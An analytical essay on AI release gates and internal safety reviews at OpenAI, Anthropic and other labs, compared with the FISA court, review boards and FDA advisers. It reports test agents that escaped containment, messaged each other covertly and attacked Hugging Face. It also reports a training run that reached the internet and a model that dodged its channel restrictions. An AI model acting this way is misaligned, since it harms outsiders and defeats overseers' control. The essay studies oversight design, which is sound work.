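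OpenAI then changed the rule, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well and the other results look good. If this rule had applied in April, someone would have had to find out what was bothering the testers before the launch. The promise seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model was deceptive, though it might have done so anyway to avoid another embarrassing product.

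OpenAI's formal safety framework, published ten days before the update, covers risks of mass death or enormous economic damage. It wasn't designed to catch flattery, and OpenAI left persuasion and the emotional effects of its models to other policies.

### The board that dismissed Altman

When a chief executive refuses to comply with a release gate, the gate works only if the board can enforce it. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days.

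More than 700 of OpenAI's approximately 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Microsoft, the lead investor, also pressed the board to rehire him (GZERO Media, *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*). Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats. Both were witnesses at the 2026 trial, according to Fortune (2026).

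OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in a dispute that was not about a release. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" between the directors and management, and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). It concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

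McCauley's testimony doesn't quite contradict this, but she listed resistance to oversight among the board's concerns and said that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Directors can worry about safety without having a particular dangerous product in mind, because they can't judge the next model if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

The directors prepared badly for Altman's removal. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had suggested people to interview in his memo, but he didn't know whether anyone had followed up. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Yet he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

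Those employees had a lot to lose. Kokotajlo, who had joined only in 2022, held OpenAI equity worth about $1.7 million when he left in 2024. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director whose only duty is to the mission can defend that answer, but it gave employees with shares and careers there little reason to stay.

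Even Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against Altman, worked to bring him back. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. Toner thought Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own support could decide it. If Toner is right, the board might have survived if it had secured the support of one or two senior executives in advance.

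The episode shows that legal authority over a chief executive can be nearly useless when the staff and the main investor can take the business elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about release gates, because a four-week delay to one model would not put anyone's shares at risk as Altman's removal did, and few people would resign over it. A narrow power to halt releases, for reasons the board could explain to employees, might have let the directors enforce their authority before the relationship broke down. They would also have needed to gather evidence first-hand.

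OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now has such a power, and at least one of its known members, Adam D'Angelo, has opposed Altman before. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and kept his board seat. Sutskever recalls that D'Angelo was most likely the director who asked him to write the memo.

### OpenAI's adjustable framework

A company that would fail its own standard can change the standard. A clause on rivals' releases in OpenAI's framework allows this, as long as OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

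The clause could let OpenAI lower its requirements substantially. Suppose Larch, the invented model from the first section, needs a filter that blocks 95% of hacking requests, and a rival then releases an equally skilled model whose filter blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to conclude that the change hardly raises the overall risk. That is plausible if attackers can use the rival's model instead, but less so if that model is expensive or available only to approved customers.

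When the SAG judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the framework also has it consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A rival's launch could therefore lead the group to accept Larch's existing filter without anyone invoking the clause, and perhaps without a public announcement.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment. To prevent abuse, the SSC or an outside evaluator could confirm that the conditions hold, and the lower standard could expire after a few months unless they confirmed the conditions again.

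**GPT-5.3-Codex.** A company can also interpret its standard generously. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cyber ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misalignment that its published framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from causing harm on its own initiative, while others stop people from misusing it. The group said the release therefore broke California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

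OpenAI replied that it had complied. In its view, the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the SAG's judgment, and conceded that the requirement's wording was ambiguous.

The framework's wording partly supports both sides. For High cyber ability, it requires misalignment safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment", with no exception for models that lack autonomy. But the accompanying description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework calls for a misalignment report on any model with High ability in a tracked area, but lists this as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy. The critics' reading is more natural because the requirement itself is unconditional. On that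 reading, any breach would have begun when OpenAI's staff started using the model on a large scale, rather than at the public launch.

The matter was still unresolved in September, when Not For Private Gain described the alleged violation as something "some have claimed". OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the text or publishing its interpretation before the launch. The SAG's agreement does little to settle the matter, since OpenAI's leadership appoints the group.

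In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally.

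The newer document is stricter in one respect, because it counts much smaller disasters as catastrophic. But it is also the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under SB 53. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on safeguards for internal use, might now have little basis in the enforceable text. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted this, since the European code also called for a framework. The law could remove the doubt by requiring the enforceable document to be at least as strict as the company's other safety promises.

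**The missing Critical standard.** The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt development of any such model until the company had specified some, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. When GPT-6 Astra seemed to be reaching it in August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing and announced protections such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra to the first customers within a week, without having updated the framework.

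Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with slowing down, but objects that it was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could answer that it did specify safeguards, though not in the framework, and that it had promised a rewrite on 18 August. That probably satisfies the wording, but it defeats much of the purpose, because people with a finished and valuable model were deciding how much protection it needed. OpenAI would have had to decide this earlier if the framework had barred the release of any Critical model until the SSC had approved a written standard.

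### Anthropic's revisions

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before a model launch. At the time, the policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own security and deployment safeguards. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required the security safeguards for the third level, ASL-3, to protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access and the skill to exploit it. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3.

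Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's published revision history. The change was defensible, since skilled insiders are among the hardest attackers to stop and ASL-3 still covered criminal groups and other outside hackers. But the company would soon have to meet the standard for the first time, so critics could reasonably suspect that it had adjusted the standard to match its existing security. Outsiders can't confirm that suspicion without knowing whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version.

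Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, went much further by removing a central commitment. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to hold back training or deployment of a sufficiently dangerous model until the required safeguards were in place. The new version relies instead on the Risk Reports and the executives' judgment of them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The argument is that a careful company that stops alone falls behind while less careful ones continue. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the original commitment, and a promise to stop is of little use if it lapses once stopping would put the company at a disadvantage.

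Anthropic revised the policy 19 days after it launched Claude Opus 4.6, so the revision can't have been necessary for that launch. The revised policy did govern the launch of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced six weeks after the revision. But Anthropic offered Mythos only to approved organisations, which is evidence against the idea that it had loosened the policy to release that model.

Later versions both tightened and loosened the standard. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews, but by version 3.4 fewer of the decisions that relied on marginal risk needed approval from the board and the Trust.

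It would help if Anthropic needed the trustees' consent to loosen a standard, rather than just having to consult them. A waiting period would also help. For example, a looser standard could apply only to models whose training began after Anthropic had published it. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have launched Claude Opus 4 until it met the old standard on insiders.

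## Does a gate at public release come too late?

A release gate comes too late to prevent any harm a model does while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally. A model can affect the outside world as soon as it can run programs or reach a network, which may be months before anyone sets a launch date. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

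The main evidence is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by two models that OpenAI was testing. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so no launch review would have covered it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already past that stage, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to customers in June. A gate at public release therefore could not have prevented the attack.

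### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could break into software. The models worked as agents that could run programs and take many steps without a person directing them. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and offline, but on 12 May, during training, an agent left a message for others in a shared internal service, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity at about that time, according to OpenAI's technical report.

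On 27 June a security tool warned of suspicious activity on the research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service they had been using. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

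Agents were back on the internet a day later. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain.

OpenAI learned of the harm from Hugging Face, not from its own monitoring. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had also affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity on its own network. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own models were the attackers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

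The decision on 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, and the on-call staff may have thought that the agents were still contained. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. Waiting would have delayed some test results, but not any launch of the prototype.

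OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet the internal team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had connected it to the tests eight days before the response began. If the restart had needed a reviewer's approval, the reviewer could have asked for all earlier reports about these agents. That might not have been enough, since the agents later used a weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about. But the reviewer could have insisted on closer monitoring or a smaller test without knowing about the weakness.

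The test was also more dangerous than the finished product would have been. OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its public models to measure the models' full abilities. In a later experiment, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were also not running during these tests. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point of the breach, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had studied the attack closely by then, so the replay was easier than catching something new.

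OpenAI requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development, but this rule is of limited help here because staff run hacking tests partly to find out which threshold a model has reached. Safeguards that depend on the result can't protect anyone during the first test, so that test needs protections based on the worst result staff think is plausible.

Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also reached other organisations' systems during tests, in both cases because of an outside vendor's configuration error. IBTimes UK, citing the state's complaint, reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

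### What did the Safety and Security Committee know?

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the agents before the attack. Someone could have done so on at least four occasions: the team's discovery in late May, the alert on 27 June, the loss of the server in early July, and the restart on 7 July. In September, Not For Private Gain asked how OpenAI had informed the committee of these events and what the committee had done in response.

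The committee probably didn't know about the message board, since even the leaders of OpenAI's incident response were unaware of it. It might have heard about the compromised server, which was a serious security incident in its own right. If it did, it matters most whether the committee also knew that OpenAI was about to restart the tests. Its powers might not have covered that decision, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has never published its definition of "safety and security". The committee could at least have asked for a delay, as it had done with releases.

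The committee's role after the attack is clearer. On 21 July, OpenAI put its review of the incident under the committee's oversight and said it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls. A week later it promised to take the completed review to both the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Overseeing the review is a sensible job for a safety committee, but the investigation should also cover what the committee itself knew, and someone other than its members would be better placed to investigate that.

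The outside investigation didn't answer that question. Two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days (METR, 2026). They studied the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July, dates that OpenAI had set (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Those dates excluded the discovery in May and the decision on 27 June, when staff had their first chances to stop the agents.

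### The pauses in training

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed each job before letting it resume, Help Net Security reports. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold then and restarted ten days later.

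Sam Altman, the chief executive, said "we have paused" when he announced the August pause, and he didn't mention a committee. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said teams could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took. On the public evidence, management ordered the pause and decided when to end it. The SSC was receiving briefings on the new controls at the time, so it probably knew about the pause and may have pressed for it in private.

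The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September a model in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said that the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, which caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

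Since August, OpenAI had expected responders to pause any activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The September run lasted about five times that long. OpenAI hasn't said whether this rule covered the September alert, but it can't have considered the escape minor, because it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In June, too, staff had investigated an alert and let the agents continue. Better monitoring would not have changed either decision, because in both cases a person had the warning and didn't stop the work.

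OpenAI's published accounts don't identify who ordered the September pause or who approved the restart. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the models had no internet access when training resumed.

OpenAI lost training time in both pauses, and nobody outside the company would have noticed if it had kept training. The pauses are therefore better evidence of caution than a press statement about a future model. But both were emergency stops, whereas a gate would have required someone to approve the work before the agents escaped.

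### A review before each stage

OpenAI has since added approvals at earlier points. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A job needs Control Room's permission each time it requests output from the model, and if the system fails, it refuses all requests. Any research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Control Room is close to the technical lock that was missing when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, because a researcher can't ignore a refusal. It would have helped in September if someone had given the order to stop, or if the monitor had given it automatically.

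Nine days later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI set out its safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. Suppose Larch, the invented model from the first section, starts training in October, goes to staff in December and is due for release on 1 March. The approvals might work like this:

- **October:** Researchers need an approved safety case before agents can run. They have to explain what Larch could do if it misbehaved, what would contain it and who would stop it.
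- **December:** Before staff can use Larch for practical work, a review considers whether it stays within its permissions when it has access to real code and messages.
- **March:** The final review considers what millions of strangers could do with Larch, including people who are trying to misuse it.

The December review matters because staff can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI relies more on isolation during research, but once staff are using the model, it has to rely more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

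OpenAI had a problem at this stage earlier in 2026, when it gave staff access to a model designed for long tasks and the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions. Once, it posted publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions were to use only Slack. OpenAI paused internal use, fixed the weaknesses and resumed on a limited scale, as NDTV Profit reported in *AI Breaking Free?*. OpenAI's earlier tests had evidently missed the behaviour, so a review based on those tests might have approved the model. Giving access to only a few staff at first would have limited the damage from such a mistake.

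The review between research and internal deployment would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the prototype was still in the research stage. Only requiring approval before the test or before the restart could have stopped it. The safety cases for research jobs therefore address the attack more directly than the reviews between stages do, though OpenAI emphasizes the reviews more in its summary of the new process.

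A safety case for one stage can't simply carry over to another, because it covers only "a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). If Larch is safe for customers because a filter blocks hacking requests, that argument doesn't apply to a test with the filter off. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied safety cases to development as well as deployment, and suggested using them for decisions about internal use.

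It is unclear who approves OpenAI's safety cases or conducts the reviews. If the team that wants to run a job can approve its own safety case, the approval adds little. OpenAI doesn't describe any requirement for the SAG or the SSC to consent. The SSC's part-time directors couldn't read a safety case for every research job, but they could approve the rules, examine a sample of cases and require their own consent before work restarts after a serious escape.

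The outside evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November are starting with models in training and internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro reports. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and one claim they will check is that models have not tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that Altman had promised them the same access as an employee, and they are not getting it. The agreements let the evaluators see evidence and publish findings, but apparently don't let them stop a run.

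The new reviews may also be hard to enforce. OpenAI described them in a blog post, and it says its legally enforceable framework covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The Hugging Face attack fits that description fairly well, but OpenAI could still skip a review before internal use without clearly breaching the framework.

### Internal gates at other companies

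Testing during training is common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found early on that companies' policies provided for it and set conditions for halting development. Meta and Microsoft promise to stop or pause development if a risk becomes too great. But promising to stop after finding a problem is different from requiring approval before staff can use the model.

Google DeepMind has come closest to requiring approval, because its framework has covered some large internal deployments since September 2025. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that under DeepMind's plans for dealing with misuse, a body such as one of its safety councils reviews and approves the response when a model reaches an "alert threshold". DeepMind requires this approval for the most capable models, whereas OpenAI's newer system covers every research job that uses agents but doesn't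 name the approver.

Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model doesn't require a review before staff start using the model. Any of these companies may have stricter, unpublished internal rules, particularly after the escapes of 2026.

### Why release still needs its own gate

Release gives far more people access to a model, and some of them will want to misuse it. A company knows who its employees are, can record what they do and can dismiss them, but it can't do the same with millions of customers. A model that would help a criminal make a weapon may do no harm in a laboratory where nobody wants to make one, so most of the risk comes from releasing it.

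This argument is much stronger for published weights, because no company can recall them. OpenAI can take down a model it hosts, as Raj notes, but that can't undo an attack someone has already carried out with the model's help.

A review at release can also catch faults that began in training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents increased during a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face prototype, and that training had rewarded some forms of cheating. Such behaviour could persist in the finished model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, after late tests found bad behaviour that customers would otherwise have had to deal with.

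Internal gates that are too strict can weaken the release gate. Reviewers need to know how dangerous a model is with its safeguards removed, and staff can only find out by running tests like the one that went wrong. If a company stops all such tests, its reviewers will have less evidence by the launch date. OpenAI seems to have recognised this in August, when it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems.

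The table compares what a competent review at each point could catch.

| Risk | Before a training run or test | Before staff use | Before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and attack outsiders | Best chance, including before any restart | Too late | Too late |
| A model exceeds its permissions in everyday work | Can catch it if the tests resemble real work | Best chance to protect the company and its contacts | Protects customers only |
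| Someone steals the weights from the company | Best chance, since the weights exist from the start of training | Can limit who has access | Too late for theft during development |
| Criminals use the model for hacking or weapons | Can give early warning | Can check for misuse by staff | Best chance |
| A fault appears only with many users, as with GPT-4o's flattery | Unlikely to catch it | May give a hint | Can require a small trial first |
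| Outsiders remove the safeguards from published weights | Can give early warning | Can't prevent it | Last chance |

If a company could have only one gate, the best place for it would depend on the model. For an open-weight model with modest abilities, the decision to publish matters most. For a prototype that can find unknown weaknesses in software and will never go on sale, the only useful gate is the one before someone connects it to a network.

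## What does it show when a gate seldom says no?

A gate that seldom blocks a release could be a formality that lets flawed models through, or a strict review that finds few problems because the company fixes its models beforehand. Outsiders can't tell which from the refusal rate alone. AI companies are therefore hard to judge, because most of what outsiders know about their review committees concerns refusals and delays, such as the two formal requests that Zico Kolter described in court. Courts, medical regulators and NASA have left fuller records of their reviews, which suggest what else to count.

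### Two gates with the same refusal rate

How often a gate blocks a model depends on three numbers. Let u be the share of candidate models that have a serious fault, s the share of those models that staff fix before the review, and d the share of the remaining faulty models that the gate catches. The gate then blocks u(1 − s)d of all candidates, and u(1 − s)(1 − d) reach the public with the fault. These formulas leave out false alarms, in which the gate blocks a sound model.

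The table applies it to two imaginary companies, each with 1,000 candidate models and u = 0.3. All the numbers are illustrative. I chose 1,000 to avoid fractions, though it is far more models than any company would review.

| | Careful company, strict gate (s = 0.9, d = 0.8) | Careless company, lax gate (s = 0.2, d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious fault | 300 | 300 |
| Fixed before review | 270 | 60 |
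| Still faulty at the gate | 30 | 240 |
| Blocked | 24 (2.4%) | 24 (2.4%) |
| Released with the fault | 6 (0.6%) | 216 (21.6%) |

Both gates block 2.4% of candidates, but the careless company releases 36 times as many faulty models. An outsider who knew only how often each gate blocks a model would rate them equally.

The outsider could tell the two companies apart if they also knew how many faulty models had got through. Dividing the number of blocked models by the number of faulty ones that reached the gate gives d, whatever u and s are. That is 24 out of 30 at the careful company and 24 out of 240 at the careless one. But somebody would first have to find the faults that the reviewers missed.

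### Faults that staff fix because the gate exists

The formula treats s as fixed for each company, but a gate can raise it. Engineers who expect a strict review of Larch, the invented model due out on 1 March, will probably test its filter in January, because a failure in late February would make them miss the launch date.

If the careful company fixed only half of its faults when it had no gate, it would release 15% of its candidates with a serious fault, instead of 0.6%. Refusals account for only 2.4 points of that difference. The other 12 points come from faults that staff fixed earlier because they knew a review was coming, which would not appear in a list of refusals. Such a gate is not a formality even in a year when it refuses nothing, because the company would have released different models without it.

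Any committee that has never refused a model can use deterrence as an excuse, claiming that its reputation made staff prepare more carefully. The claim is more believable if there is evidence of that preparation, such as tests that staff repeated or a launch date that they moved before the committee met. It becomes less believable with time, because staff who have watched 30 models pass may conclude that the reviewers will pass anything, and stop preparing.

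### How much 20 approvals should change your mind

Suppose, again for illustration, that a real gate delays 15% of releases and a formality delays 2%. A formality can have some delays because the company would have postponed a few releases even without reviewers.

If an outsider sees 20 reviews and no delays, the chance of that record is about 4% for the real gate (0.85^20) and about 67% for the formality (0.98^20). The record is therefore about 17 times as likely if the gate is a formality. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 95% sure that the gate is a formality.

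The real gate would have a 23% chance of exactly two delays in 20 reviews, and the formality a 5% chance, so that record would favour the real gate by about 4 to 1. A single delay would still favour the formality, by about 2 to 1.

These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that a real gate delays 15% of releases. If staff prepare so well that it delays only 3%, the chance of 20 reviews without a delay is 54% for a real gate and 67% for a formality, so a record with no delays is almost no help in telling them apart. Two delays would also be weak evidence, favouring the real gate by only about 2 to 1.

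By the same arithmetic, two delays among OpenAI's 12 main releases would favour a real gate by about 14 to 1 if real gates delay 15% of releases, but by only 2 to 1 if they delay 3%. Nobody outside the company knows which rate is closer. The calculation also treats the reviews as independent, but the same few people review closely related models, so the 12 reviews provide less evidence than 12 independent ones would.

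### A court that refused 11 requests in 33 years

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether federal agencies may secretly wiretap or search people to gather foreign intelligence. Agencies sent it 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and it refused 11, according to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* Critics have often cited this 99.97% approval rate as proof that the court is a formality.

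Clarke argues that the rate proves very little, because the agencies choose what to submit. An application takes time, and a refusal embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again. Those lawyers have also had thousands of chances to learn what the judges accept.

The FISA court even tells the government in advance how it is likely to rule. The government has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. One of the court's own lawyers analyses it and passes on the duty judge's preliminary view. The government can then add evidence, ask for less or drop the request before it files a final version. *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* (Lin, 2015) adds that officials probably don't want refusals mentioned in their performance reviews.

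The court's influence therefore looks very different depending on whether the count includes what happens before its final decision. In 2013 the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, and the court refused none and modified 34, or about 2%. But Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate that 24.4% of matters over three months of that year had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The government had withheld other applications, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. Walton conceded that it can be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

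A 2015 law requires the U.S. foreign intelligence surveillance courts to publish yearly figures for orders granted, modified and denied, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. For 2025, a letter from the Department of Justice (2026) gives figures for both final and proposed applications. The court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, or 3%. But the government had started with 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches. The court modified 82 of those, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39%.

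The larger count depends on how the Administrative Office defines denials and modifications. It records a denial when the government drops an application after learning that the court would not grant it, and a modification when the court narrows the target, shortens the surveillance or adds a reporting duty. It doesn't count changes that the government makes to its own application, such as facts added after a judge's question, so even 39% leaves out some of the court's influence.

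Counting the changes doesn't remove the ambiguity, though. In 2024 the court modified or partly denied about 26% of the same kinds of application. The rise to 39% could mean that the judges became stricter (a higher d in the formula) or that the government's lawyers became careless (a lower s).

Comparing the court with similar bodies is also inconclusive. Clarke points out that judges approved 99.93% of the 50,419 ordinary wiretap requests made between 1968 and 2012, so the surveillance court's rate is normal where a judge hears only one side. But Clarke acknowledges that a sceptic could call ordinary wiretap hearings a formality too.

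The best evidence of what the court misses is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), which found breaches of the FBI's fact-checking rules in all 29 approved applications it examined. The department then told the court about 209 errors, four of which it considered material. The FBI is supposed to keep a file with support for every factual claim in an application, but for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications the file was missing, destroyed or incomplete.

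So the court often won changes to the terms of surveillance, but it relied on facts it could not check. The person under surveillance doesn't know about the hearing, and nobody at the hearing has a reason to dispute the FBI's account. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have the same weakness, since it learns about models from the company's employees. The audit's evidence is also limited, because it covered only 29 applications in detail and the department that had made the errors also judged which ones mattered.

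The court handles hundreds of similar requests a year, whereas an AI company's committee might see ten models, each with abilities that the last one lacked. The company's staff therefore have much less practice at predicting what the reviewers will accept, and a near-perfect approval rate is harder to explain by good preparation alone. However, staff work for the same company as the reviewers and can ask for their opinion on any day.

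### An ethics board and an invented gel

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found a way to measure d directly for institutional review boards. These panels have to approve a trial of a new drug or medical device on people before it can begin. Some of the boards are businesses paid by the companies whose trials they review.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the test. GAO investigators invented a device company, a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence, and a gel that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The gel matched several of the government's examples of high-risk devices. The investigators kept parts of the study plan vague and falsely stated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the gel for sale. They then sent the plan to three commercial boards, which they picked because the boards asked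 for relatively little paperwork.

Two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned, which didn't exist. A member of the other later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB, asked for a consent form in simpler language and then approved the trial by seven votes to none. It described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". A quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no record of the clearance.

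The investigators had planted the fault, so they knew that the plan was bad and that nobody had fixed it. In the formula, u is therefore 1 and s is 0, and the share of plans that a board blocks is d. One miss is some evidence that d is low, but it isn't proof. A strict gate that catches 80% of faults would still miss one in five, while a lax gate that catches only 10% would miss nine in ten. With these illustrative values, a miss is 4.5 times as likely at the lax gate as at the strict one.

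Coast's ordinary record had been less informative than the gel case. At a 2009 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit*, Representative Edward Markey said that, according to its own documents, Coast had approved all 356 proposals it reviewed in five years, with only one of 2,492 votes against. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed this. He said that Coast had approved more studies than that, that the figures might come from its audits, and that some audits had reversed earlier approvals. Even if Markey was right, Coast could have explained the approvals by saying that its clients sent it good proposals, which it couldn't say about the gel.

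The chair of Coast's board told congressional staff that she had voted for the trial without reading the whole plan. Five months later, after Congress asked about the study, a team at Coast checked the company, its phone numbers and the licence, and found in three or four hours that the company didn't exist. Coast could have made these checks earlier but hadn't. Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* that the FDA found Coast had broken several rules, and that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under the FDA's authority.

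Three boards are too few to estimate how many are lax, especially since GAO had looked for boards with light paperwork. Officials also disagreed about the danger. Joanne Less of the FDA told the hearing that a device this risky also needed the agency's approval, so Coast's vote should not have been enough to start a trial. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career, including the two that recognised the plan as dangerous, so d can be high for one kind of fault and low for another. An AI committee might likewise judge a weak filter well but fail to notice that a test report is wrong.

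### Drug advisers who often say no

The FDA asks outside experts to vote in public on whether it should approve certain drugs. The votes are advisory. In a 2023 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Daval, Teng and colleagues compared the votes with the agency's decisions from 2010 to 2021. On new drugs, the experts voted in favour 147 times and against 60 times.

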